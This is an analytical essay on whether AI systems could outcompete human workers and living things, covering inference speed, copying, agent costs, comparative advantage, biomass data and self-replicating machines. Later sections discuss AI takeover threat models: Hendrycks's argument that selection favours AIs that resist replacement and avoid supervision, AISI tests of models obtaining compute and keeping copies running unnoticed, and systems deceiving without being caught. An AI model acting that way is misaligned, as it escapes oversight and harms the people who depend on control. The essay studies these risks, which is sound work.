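Artificial Analysis gives a speed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* covers two other leading models. The faster services run on unusual chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes one that uses hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports a test of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, reports the highest speed in the table, for a small 2024 model that the start-up Taalas has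 built into its own hardware.

| | Tokens per second | Multiple of Cannell's figure for thought |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | about 3 | 0.3 |
| Person reading | about 5 | 0.5 |
| Person thinking (Cannell) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 43 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 104 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 98 |
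| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas hardware | 17,000 | 1,700 |

At standard speeds, the most capable models write 5 to 10 times as fast as Cannell's estimate of the speed of human thought. Special hardware raises this to about 100 times, which is still only a hundredth of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure. The Taalas chip comes closer to that figure, but its model has only 8 billion parameters and is much less capable than the others.

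The Cerebras result shows that 50 tokens per second is not a fixed ceiling, and it also supports Cannell's account of the trade-offs involved in running faster. Each Cerebras chip is the size of a dinner plate and keeps 44 gigabytes of very fast memory beside its arithmetic circuits. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, so Cerebras has to spread it over about 20 machines. According to VentureBeat, the company said it couldn't serve six other models at the same time. Cerebras also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. This avoids some of the waiting in Erdil's calculation.

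A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish a task. According to *Artificial Analysis' GPT-6 Astra* page, the model takes 19.2 minutes per test task and scores 57 at its highest effort, and takes 3.1 minutes and scores 43 at its lowest. At about 50 tokens per second, it could write some 58,000 tokens in 19.2 minutes. A person thinking at a fifth of that speed would finish at the same time if they needed a fifth as many steps.

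Erdil gives a similar example from chess. In 1997, programs on ordinary home computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time to compute their moves. The first AI system to match people at a difficult job may therefore be slower than they are. People may not stay faster for long, since better chips and software would soon speed the system up.

### Copies and shared learning

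Even at human speed, an AI system has an advantage over people because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Mistral Large 4 takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection can copy in about 13 minutes. Training a surgeon or an engineer takes more than 20 years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. The number of copies that can run at once still depends on the available hardware.

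Yudkowsky and Soares add that copies could "trade experiences". Something like this already happens during training. Many chips hold copies of the same network, and each chip uses different text to calculate how every parameter should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each copy learns from the text given to all of them.

It is harder to combine copies by averaging their parameters after they have worked separately for a long time. The same parameter may by then play a different role in each copy, so averaging could damage what both have learned. Copies can still exchange written notes, as people do, and read them much faster than people can, but a note leaves out a lot of what its writer knows.

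Copies also make the same mistakes. If one copy misreads a contract, a thousand copies checking its work may misread it in the same way, whereas a thousand lawyers probably wouldn't. Giving the copies different instructions or training helps, but it makes sharing between them somewhat harder.

A company with spare chips would find it harder to build one larger mind than to run many copies. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that doubling a computer's size takes twice as many processors but more than twice as many connections, if the processors are to communicate as quickly as before. Separate copies avoid this problem because they rarely need to exchange much information. Spare computing power is therefore easiest to use on work that divides into separate jobs, such as answering customers or testing thousands of programs.

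### Birds and aircraft

In the debate over Cannell's essays, a commenter called Vaniver compared brains and computers to birds and jets. A bird may use less energy per mile, but a jet flies faster and carries hundreds of passengers. Similarly, an AI system could be much less efficient than a brain and still outcompete it by using more energy.

The brain uses little enough power to make this plausible. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 160 gigawatts, less than a twentieth of the world's average electricity supply of about 3,500 gigawatts. By the earlier estimate, present chips would need roughly 2 kilowatts to run each copy of a brain-sized network, so a 1-gigawatt power station could run about 500,000 copies, more than enough to compete with every specialist in many professions.

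If each copy uses 2 kilowatts, all the world's electricity would run fewer than 2 billion of them. So efficiency matters little for the first million copies, but a great deal if machines are to do as much thinking as all of humanity. Smaller networks such as Mistral Large 4 would need much less electricity, though they can't yet do everything a person can.

According to a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell did not think an energy shortage would hold back early AI systems, but he expected energy to become a growing share of their cost. The commenter took this as a concession, because a company can make up for poor efficiency by spending more. That seems right as long as the work earns more than the electricity costs. Efficiency becomes decisive when AI companies compete mainly with one another, because the one with the lowest energy bill can then undercut the rest.

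Yudkowsky and Soares think a strong advantage in only one or two respects might be enough for machines to dominate. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. But the Spanish also had many local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents, which makes the example less clear. It suggests that a group can win without being better at everything, but it doesn't show how large an advantage in thinking alone would have to be.

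### What an agent costs

An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, often using software such as a web browser. Suppose that one agent keeps 1 kilowatt of equipment busy all year, and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour:

1 kilowatt × 8,760 hours × $0.10 = $876

The hardware costs more. Its price varies a great deal, so the table assumes three prices for a kilowatt's worth of chips and their share of the building, and a life of four years:

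| Hardware price | Hardware per year | Electricity per year | Total per hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,500 | $876 | $0.39 | 26% |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $876 | $1.24 | 8% |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $876 | $2.95 | 3% |

A person paid $60,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $30 per hour, not counting office space or insurance. The agent costs a tenth of that even in the most expensive row, and it works more than four times as many hours in a year. If electricity cost three times as much, the cost in the middle row would rise only from $1.24 to $1.44 per hour.

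Customers pay much more than this for the best models. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24 for a task that takes 19.2 minutes, or $19.50 per hour. The price has to cover the model's training and its maker's staff, and the agent may be using more than a kilowatt. But prices are falling quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a 20% lower price per token for the successor model. The company also says the new model scores higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

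An employer cares about the cost of work that is good enough to use. If somebody has to check each attempt, then:

cost per usable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an agent's attempt at a job costs $6 and a person paid $30 an hour spends half an hour checking it, for a total of $21. If a quarter of attempts succeed, each usable result costs $84. Someone paid the same rate who could do the job in three hours would cost $90, so the agent saves only $6. At a success rate of 90%, a usable result costs about $23.

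If the agent were free but still succeeded only a quarter of the time, each result would cost $60, so reliability can matter more than cheap computing. The one-in-four rate is plausible, since the best models did only slightly better on FrontierCode's real programming tasks. The formula also leaves out any harm from failed attempts, and a mistake that affects a patient or a bank account could cost far more than an hour's wages.

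### Displacement without new physics

These savings don't require machines near the Landauer limit, or even machines that out-compute the brain. A machine can displace a worker as soon as its usable work is cheaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) builds on this point to argue that people could lose control of their future through a long series of small changes, without a sudden leap in AI or any openly hostile machine.

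Competition from AI might start with a company that replaces some of its staff because an AI system is cheaper. Its competitors have to do the same or charge higher prices. As more firms follow, a share of income shifts from workers to the owners of the machines. Governments then depend less on taxes from wages, and perhaps less on workers' cooperation. Each decision can make sense to whoever makes it, even if nearly everyone would prefer to avoid the result.

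Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. An employer who needs skilled workers has to offer decent conditions, and a state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If machines did those jobs, people would still have votes and property, but they could no longer threaten to stop working. Kulveit and colleagues argue that preventing this would take international coordination, regulation and new research.

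Cannell expects something similar. He thinks people will die when they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive, while AI systems can be patient because they don't age. He also thinks people will stay useful for a long time as efficient general-purpose robots after AI has taken most of the better-paid intellectual jobs.

The weakest step in the argument seems to be from lost wages to lost control. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries, although most don't work. While voters still had power, they could tax the owners of machines or give everyone a share in the machines. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, adds that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped for a few decades while AI systems still needed human checking, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

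### Comparative advantage

Even if one side is better at everything, both can gain when each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output. David Ricardo set out this theory of comparative advantage in 1817 to explain trade between countries, and it is economists' standard reply to the claim that a better worker must leave everyone else without a job.

Suppose an AI agent can write 100 summaries or check 20 invoices in an hour, and a person can write one summary or check two invoices. The agent is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to check one invoice, the agent could write five summaries, while the person could write only half of one. If the agent's time is limited, the person should check invoices. Each hour the person does this saves the agent six minutes, in which it can write ten more summaries.

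So the person still has something worth selling, but not necessarily at a price that anyone could live on. If the agent costs $20 per hour, nobody will pay a person more than $2 per hour to check invoices. In general:

highest wage = price of an agent's hour × person's hourly output ÷ agent's hourly output

If an hour of an agent's time costs $400, the person could earn up to $40. At $1.24, the middle cost in the table above, the limit would be about 12 cents. Ricardo's argument shows that trade can benefit both sides, but it puts no lower limit on wages.

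People who rely on comparative advantage can answer that the agent's time will stay expensive. Chips and electricity are limited, and if AI can cure diseases or design better machines, nobody will want to waste it on invoices. Cerebras told VentureBeat in 2026 that AI companies were facing "a capacity crunch", and that Anthropic kept running out of capacity. While such shortages last, people do plenty of work that machines could do.

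That answer depends on how quickly companies can build more machines. When an hour of an agent's work sells for much more than it costs, companies have a strong reason to add chips until the price falls. If a shortage of electricity or land stops them, AI companies could bid up the price of both, which people also need, so wages might hold steady while the cost of living rose.

The wage limit doesn't apply to work that machines can't do. An agent that can't repair a pipe doesn't compete with a plumber at any price, and demand for plumbers might grow as the economy gets richer. Some customers will also pay for a human nurse or musician even when a machine is just as good. It is uncertain how many people could make a living from such work, especially if displaced office workers all try to enter the same few trades.

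### Signs from 2026

Results from 2026 support both sides. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra improved by 6.2 percentage points on the company's internal test of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance, while producing 22% fewer tokens. It also says the model's pass rate on a set of legal assignments was more than twice that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. If customers get the same results in their own work, the savings would soon be too large for employers to ignore.

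These figures come from a seller, though, and a doubled pass rate may still be low. Other evidence suggests that AI mostly works alongside people, as METR found it did in Anthropic's research. VentureBeat reports that large finance and healthcare companies were testing the fast Kimi service on their real workloads, which falls short of handing whole jobs over to it.

Higher output doesn't determine employment either. If AI halves the hours needed to write a program, programmers lose work unless customers buy at least twice as many programs. They might, because people have often found new uses for software when it became cheaper. The effect could also differ within a profession. Senior staff who check the AI system's work may become more valuable while firms hire fewer beginners, and this change might not show up in the total number of jobs for years.

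### Delays that thinking can't remove

Fast thinking speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. Suppose a project takes 60 days of thought and 40 days of waiting for experiments. An AI system that thinks ten times faster finishes in 46 days, and one that thinks 100 times faster finishes in just under 41. Even an infinitely fast thinker would need 40 days, so the project can never go more than 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then:

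overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Tests of AI systems often leave out the time that real experiments take. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra leads a science test in which models run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. A simulation can produce a result in seconds, while a culture of living cells may need days to grow, and a medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

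Construction has similar delays. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and a power station can take years to build. Machines also can't move faster than their materials allow. The chip engineer who argued with Erdil made this point about robots. Making a robot's controller react a million times faster than a person helps little if its motors can't keep up and its cameras still need time to collect light for each picture.

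Better thinking can reduce some of these delays indirectly, since a good theory may make half the experiments unnecessary and a good simulation can replace some of the others. Copies help when experiments don't depend on one another. A laboratory that tests 1,000 materials for a day each needs nearly three years with one test bench but only a day with 1,000. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra benches don't help, and faster thinking only shortens the time spent deciding what to try next.

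## Machines against living things

An AI system can take over an accountant's work by doing it more cheaply, but to displace an oak tree, machines would have to take and keep its ground, light or water. The claim that AI would outcompete living things in general is therefore a claim about ecology, where thinking is only one factor in competition.

### What displacement requires

One species outcompetes another when it leaves the other too little of something that both need. For a machine to do this to an organism, it would have to:

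- capture energy and raw materials
- produce working copies of itself, alone or with the help of factories
- survive weather, wear and attack for long enough to do so
- need something that the organism also needs

Fast copying alone isn't enough. A bacterium weighs about 10^-15 kilograms, and the fastest divide every 20 minutes or so. If nothing stopped one of these, its descendants would outweigh the Earth after about 132 doublings, or 44 hours. In practice they soon run out of food, poison themselves with their waste or get eaten.

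Copies also have to outpace losses. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that a machine able to copy itself would eventually wear out or suffer damage, and that its owners might switch it to other work. As a rough rule:

copies per lifetime = working life ÷ time to build a copy

A robot that takes two years to build a copy but breaks down after 18 months leaves 0.75 copies on average. Because each robot leaves fewer than one copy, its kind dies out even if the robots are highly intelligent.

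Two things compete only if they need some of the same resources. Whales and cacti don't compete, because they need almost none of the same things. A data centre and a wheat field might both need the same land and water, but neither has much use for what bacteria eat two kilometres underground.

### What human intelligence displaced

Humans are the best available test of whether better thinking leads to displacement. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each major group of living things contains:

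| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| Archaea (microbes that resemble bacteria) | 7 |
| Protists (amoebas and similar organisms) | 4 |
| Animals | 2 |
| Viruses | 0.2 |
| *Among the animals:* livestock | 0.1 |
| *Among the animals:* humans | 0.06 |
| *Among the animals:* wild mammals | 0.007 |

Humans make up about 0.01% of the world's biomass, roughly the same as termites. But humans and their livestock contain over 20 times as much carbon as all wild mammals. About half the species of large land mammals died out between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and humans contributed to this. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before these extinctions, and that whaling and other hunting cut the mass of marine mammals to about a fifth. Over the same period, the total mass of mammals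 rose fourfold because people bred so many cattle and pigs.

The figures for early times are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises the media and environmental groups for ignoring this uncertainty. If wild herds were once larger than the census assumed, people have displaced even more wild mammals, and the total for all mammals has grown less than fourfold.

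Estimates for recent times are more reliable. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works.

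Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began, though plants still account for about 80% of all living carbon. Crops contain only about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, so people have removed far more plant matter than they have replaced. Their census gives no earlier figure for bacteria, and its present estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. But about 90% of bacterial mass lies deep underground, where people hardly affect it.

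Human intelligence seems to have been most dangerous to animals that were large, slow to breed, good to eat or dependent on land people wanted. It has done much less harm to organisms that reproduce quickly or live on resources people can't use. People also have reasons to keep plants and bacteria, because they need plants for food and bacteria for fertile soil. Machines might have no such reasons, so humans are an imperfect guide to how machines would affect other organisms.

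People in 1850 had much the same brains as people today, and as far as anyone can tell, so did people 50,000 years ago. Most of the growth since 1850 came from better farming, medicine and fossil fuels. Thinking produced these, but only over many generations and with a great deal of equipment. The human example therefore shows that intelligence can lead to displacement, but not that extra computing does so quickly.

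### Solar panels and leaves

Machines already convert sunlight more efficiently than plants do. Physics Today's *Solar energy conversion* puts the best commercial silicon cells of its time at about 18% efficient and green plants at under 0.3%, averaged over a year. Many panels now on sale exceed 20%. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Turning plants into power houses*, when photosynthesis researcher Robert Blankenship shows audiences a picture of a cornfield and a solar array and asks which is more efficient, most people choose the corn.

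According to Scientific American, solar cells absorb light from the infrared to the ultraviolet, while plant pigments absorb only visible light. The two stages of photosynthesis also compete for that light.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a panel produces electricity and a plant stores its energy as sugar and wood. If turning the electricity into fuel wasted a third of it, the panel would still be about 40 times as efficient. But the plant uses its energy to build more plant, which no panel can do. The table compares one square metre of each, assuming that sunlight averages 200 watts over day, night and the seasons:

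| | Solar panel | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 18% | 0.3% |
| Average power | 36 watts | 0.6 watts |
| Energy needed to make it | 1,100 megajoules | 1.7 megajoules |
| Time to capture that much energy | 1 year | 33 days |
| Working life | 25 years | 6 months |
| Times it repays its energy | 25 | 5.5 |

A payback time of one year is a common estimate for panels. The leaf is assumed to have 100 grams of dry matter containing 17 megajoules per kilogram.

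The panel is 60 times as efficient as the leaf, but a leaf takes less than 1/600 as much energy to make. On energy alone, plants can therefore double their leaf area about 11 times as fast as panels could double theirs. A real plant also has to grow stems and roots, though duckweed, which floats on ponds and has hardly any of either, can double in a few days. Plants would fill an empty field faster, but panels would be better at holding it afterwards because a panel lasts long enough to return the energy used to make it many more times than a leaf does.

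Besides energy, making a solar panel takes quartz mines, furnaces, glassworks, chemical plants and the people who run them. A seed needs only water, air, light and a few minerals to start growing into another plant. For solar panels, the unit that reproduces is the whole industry that makes them, which depends on most of the rest of the economy.

However, that industry can grow quickly. The world's solar capacity has recently doubled about every three years. The world now uses an average of about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity. At 36 watts per square metre, panels could supply all of this from 97,000 square kilometres, which is about the size of Hungary and less than 0.1% of the world's land. That area would have to double nearly 11 times to cover all land. This would take a little over 30 years at the recent pace, or about 250 years if panels only kept up with electricity demand growing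 by 3% annually. Solar panels would therefore threaten plants in general only if demand for energy, from people or machines, kept rising far above what people use now.

### Drexler's machines and their limits

The fear that machines might displace all biological life is older than the digital computer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists writers who voiced it in every decade since the 1910s. In 1986, Drexler added a physical argument when he warned about artificial plants and bacteria. The plants would combine the efficiency of a solar cell with the ability to reproduce, and no animal could eat them. The bacteria could consume many kinds of food. Neither would have to descend from existing organisms by small changes, as everything in nature does. Drexler also warned that machines could be superior in the evolutionary sense without being valuable to anyone.

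He thought that such artificial bacteria could destroy the living world within days. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) examined whether physics would allow this if the machines existed, and found that heat is the tightest limit.

Building anything from molecules releases waste heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that straightforward methods would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting it all would release:

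5 × 10^15 kilograms × 10^8 joules per kilogram = 5 × 10^23 joules

The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. By Freitas's formula, a surface 4°C warmer would shed about 10^16 extra watts:

5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months

Doing the same work in 12 days would heat the surface to the boiling point of water and destroy what the machines depended on. Drexler's "matter of days" therefore looks wrong for such machines.

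The 2018 census found about half as much carbon in living things as Freitas assumed, which would halve the time. Freitas also notes that real land and sea radiate heat less well than the black surface in his formula, and that correcting for this adds about 40% to the time. With both changes, the time is a little over a year.

The limit depends heavily on how much heat the machines release. Drexler thought that releasing only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would make the process a thousand times faster. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and he doubted that early versions would be much more efficient than the enzymes in living cells.

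A shortage of particular elements would also slow the machines. In the published designs that Freitas examined, sulphur makes up 4 to 8% of the weight, compared with 0.2% of a human body. A machine living on organisms might have to process 19 to 41 times its own weight to collect enough sulphur. Such shortages also limit living things. In parts of the open ocean, plankton growth is limited by a lack of iron, despite plenty of light and water.

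The machines' materials also determine what they would compete for. Rock has very little usable energy and is only 0.03% carbon by weight, while living matter is 23% carbon and can also serve as fuel. A machine made mostly of carbon could therefore live on the same things as animals. A machine made mostly of silicon would find plenty of it in rock and almost none in living things, so it would compete with plants for light and ground but have no reason to consume them.

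Slow machines would face a different problem, because plants grow back. Freitas estimates that to outpace regrowth, machines would have to remove at least somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter per year. He also thinks such machines are very unlikely to arise by accident, since one that could live on every kind of natural food would need an extremely complicated design. In every case he examined, he expected people to notice the heat early enough to respond.

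Drexler later came to think that manufacturing doesn't need such machines. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) describes a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix to make this case. A car factory, for example, makes cars that don't have to find their own steel or carry the plans for another car. Drexler still considered runaway replicators possible in principle, but his later argument implies that nobody would have a commercial reason to build them, so they would appear only if someone wanted the replicators themselves.

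### Strong bonds and efficient cells

A separate dispute is whether a designed machine could outcompete a cell at living the way cells do. Yudkowsky thinks there is plenty of room to improve on cells, because evolved organisms are made of weak materials.

A protein is a long chain whose links are covalent bonds, in which neighbouring atoms share electrons. These bonds are strong, and breaking a double bond between two carbon atoms takes nearly 300 times kT, the typical energy of thermal jostling. But the chain has to fold before it can function, and the folded shape is held together mostly by much weaker attractions, some of only a few kT each. Yudkowsky compares them to static cling. In diamond, by contrast, covalent bonds hold every atom in place from several sides.

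According to Yudkowsky, living things are still built from folded chains because evolution can improve them only by small random changes. A loosely folded protein often survives a change to one of its links, and may do something new and useful. A rigid machine would probably jam if one part were altered. Engineers don't need every intermediate design to work, so they could use the stronger materials. He infers that microscopic machines with covalent bonds throughout could be to bacteria roughly what steel tools are to fingernails.

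One objection is that organisms rarely lack strength. Soft-bodied bacteria have done very well for billions of years, and organisms make hard materials where hardness is useful, such as shells and tooth enamel. The lignin that stiffens wood is full of covalent cross-links. Weak attractions also let proteins assemble themselves, change shape as they work and come apart for reuse. A diamond part can do none of this, so something else has to put its atoms in place.

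Yudkowsky replies to people who find microscopic self-replicating machines far-fetched by pointing to algae, which are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves. Algae prove that such machines are possible, but not that anything could outcompete algae.

Another critic, who runs a company trying to develop Drexler's kind of technology, thinks the difficulty is finding a design that works. The parts of these machines would attract one another through the weak forces between surfaces, which fast simulation methods handle poorly. According to this critic, researchers calculated some of the necessary chemical reactions very precisely, but the reactions didn't work as predicted in the laboratory. An AI system would therefore need years of experiments, however well it reasoned.

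Someone on the other side imagined 10,000 of the best engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of succeeding without any useful experiments. The critic replied that thinking for that long wouldn't tell them how many fingers he was holding behind his back. He is right that thought can't supply a fact missing from the data, but a designer can sometimes work around the gap by choosing a machine that functions either way, as engineers do when they build a bridge stronger than they expect to need.

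Cannell takes nearly the opposite view to Yudkowsky. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argues that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least energy possible. He considers energy efficiency the dominant constraint on anything that copies itself, and he predicts that no superintelligence will ever build tiny machines that are significantly more energy-efficient than cells. This claim is stronger than his claim about the brain's energy efficiency because it covers all of a cell's work. It is appealing because evolution has been testing replicators against each other for more than three billion years.

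Whether machines can outperform living things depends largely on which task is measured. By Freitas's figures, plants worldwide use about 38 megajoules of captured energy for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air. At 0.3% efficiency, capturing that much energy takes nearly 13,000 megajoules of sunlight. Even if a plant cell copies its DNA with hardly any waste, the plant as a whole loses more than 99% of the light that falls on it, so anyone trying to build a machine that outdoes plants would start with light capture.

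Critics also object that the Landauer limit applies to erasing information, while a replicator succeeds by copying itself, not by computing. Cannell's side can answer that evolution would already have found any replicator much better than a cell. The fact that it hasn't is good evidence against improvements that evolution could reach through small steps. It is weaker evidence against other improvements, since no animal has evolved a radio or a jet engine, although both work.

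### Winning without being efficient

Even if Cannell is right about how efficient cells are, something less efficient could still displace them. European rabbits overran much of Australia after settlers released them there, though nobody thinks their cells used less energy than a wallaby's. They bred fast and had left most of their predators and diseases behind. An artificial organism might also lack predators, since nothing in nature has evolved to eat it.

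Trees are an even clearer case of waste caused by competition. A plant needs leaves to catch light and roots to collect water, but about 70% of the world's plant matter is stems and trunks, most of it wood that does very little chemically. A forest would capture about as much light if every tree were one metre tall, but each tree grows a trunk because its neighbours would otherwise shade it.

People are inefficient competitors too. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but the average person now uses more than 2,000 watts counting fuel and electricity. A wolf uses much less. People displaced wolves partly by using energy that wolves couldn't, first from firewood and later from coal and oil. Machines could go further by drawing power from uranium, or from sunlight in deserts where little grows.

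A commenter on Cannell's essay argued that efficiency can be measured in many ways, such as physical tasks done per second or brain-sized minds produced per year, and that people are nowhere near the physical limit on many of them. Joules per operation is only one such measure, and it decides a contest when both sides depend on the same scarce supply of energy and have no other way to get ahead. That may be true of two kinds of algae in a dim pond, but it isn't true of a mining company and a forest.

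Access to new energy sources can also reduce competition, since a machine in a desert or in orbit takes little from any organism. The effect on living things then depends on whether the machines or their owners have a reason to expand into places where things grow.

### Copying a program and building a factory

People who say that AI can reproduce itself may mean copying a trained model, which takes only minutes, or the very different task of making the chips that the copy needs to run.

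The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the first kind of reproduction. It divides the job into stages, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running, and tests models on simplified versions of these stages in controlled settings. The best models passed very few of these tests in 2023 and more than half in 2025. They did better on the early stages than the later ones, and the institute didn't think they could yet carry out the whole sequence in the real world without somebody noticing.

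Ecologically, software that copies itself is more like a virus than a plant, because it depends on machinery that something else has built. It competes with other programs for chips and electricity. This could do people a great deal of harm, but it takes no land from plants unless people respond by building more data centres.

Reproducing the hardware is much harder. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that a semiconductor plant can't manufacture itself. It makes chips, but it is built from lenses, pumps, pipes and concrete, which other factories make using parts from still more factories. Reproducing a computer today therefore takes something close to the whole industrial economy, including the people who do much of its work.

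In one online debate about how much this dependence matters, participants imagined that every person on Earth suddenly vanished, leaving an AI system as clever as John von Neumann. It ran on a single chip and had a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. One participant expected it to fail, arguing that power grids would collapse within days without people to maintain them, the robots would break, and the supply of parts would end.

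The other participant pointed out that the system wouldn't need the grid. Solar panels can last 30 years and well-kept chips for decades, so the robots could collect more of both from abandoned buildings to run more copies of the system. In time they could build a chip industry far simpler than ours, which engineers have optimised for cost rather than simplicity.

Under the copies-per-lifetime rule, collecting old chips doesn't count as reproduction, because it uses up a fixed stock. The system would survive only if it could make new chips before the old ones wore out, perhaps in 20 or 30 years. Human engineers took 24 years to get from the first transistor in 1947 to the first microprocessor in 1971, with a working economy to support them. The machines could use existing knowledge of how it was done, but they would start with two pairs of hands. They would need robots that could repair one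 another almost indefinitely, which no present robot can do. The outcome seems to depend more on the robots than on the computing.

The outcome also depends on the starting conditions. If companies had already automated mines, power stations and chip factories because that was cheaper, the machines would start with a complete industry rather than two robots and a pile of scrap. Replacing workers could therefore make it easier for machines to displace living things, even if nobody intended it.

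### What selection might favour

Some arguments that AI would displace living things don't assume that any AI system plans to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution will act on AI systems as it does on organisms. Natural selection needs only variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and people use some much more than others.

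Hendrycks expects competition between companies, and between armies, to favour systems that act with little supervision, gain influence and resist replacement. An organisation that checks every decision would lose to one that doesn't. He also argues that the reasons animals cooperate in nature, such as kinship or the exchange of favours, may not make machines kind to people, who are not their relatives and may have little to offer in return.

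The speed of selection depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that one AI system in 1,000 has a trait that makes it spread 10% faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of systems with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so the number of generations until half of them have it is:

ln 999 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 72

With a new generation every six months, this takes 36 years. If the trait doubled a system's rate of spread, it would take only 10 generations, or five years. People would have decades to notice and remove a slightly favoured trait, but only a few years for a strongly favoured one.

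The usual reply is that people decide which AI systems spread, so the process is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. Wolves became dogs because people kept the ones that were useful and didn't bite. Developers can likewise keep the systems that follow instructions, which are generally the ones customers want. Digital copying is also almost perfect, so harmful traits can't build up through random copying errors, as they can in bacteria. Most variation comes from training that somebody chose to do.

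This reply is strong as long as people do the choosing and can tell what they have chosen. Dog breeders could see which dogs bit, but a developer who removes every system caught deceiving people may be left with either honest systems or ones that deceive without getting caught. The comparison also fails if AI systems ever make and select their successors without supervision. They would then be more like feral dogs, and Hendrycks's argument would be much stronger.

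Another argument is that machines wear out, so an AI system that maintained itself would have to keep making new parts. Each part affects its surroundings in many small ways, and parts whose side effects happen to make more such parts easier to produce will become more common, even if nobody intends this. Proponents say this would gradually make the environment more suitable for machines. Chips and chip manufacturing tolerate or require temperatures, pressures and chemicals that would kill an animal. Since no control system could track every side effect, proponents conclude that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable for people, whatever the AI system's goals. One proponent estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

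The mechanism has precedents. More than two billion years ago, microbes with no intelligence changed the atmosphere by giving off oxygen as waste, and this probably poisoned many of the organisms that lived without oxygen. People have also changed the climate while trying to do other things.

But hardware doesn't have to spread the conditions it needs. A chip factory keeps its extreme heat and toxic gases inside sealed equipment, because leaks are expensive and ruin the product. Finished chips work well at temperatures that also suit people, and they last longer if they stay cool. An AI system able to run an entire industry could presumably monitor the air and water around it and correct most problems. Supporters of the argument answer that it could correct only the side effects it detects. But a side effect too small to detect is usually too small to make a planet uninhabitable, at least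 until it grows, and by then it is easier to find. The estimate of 500 years is a guess, since nobody has measured how often such effects would arise or how many a capable system would miss.
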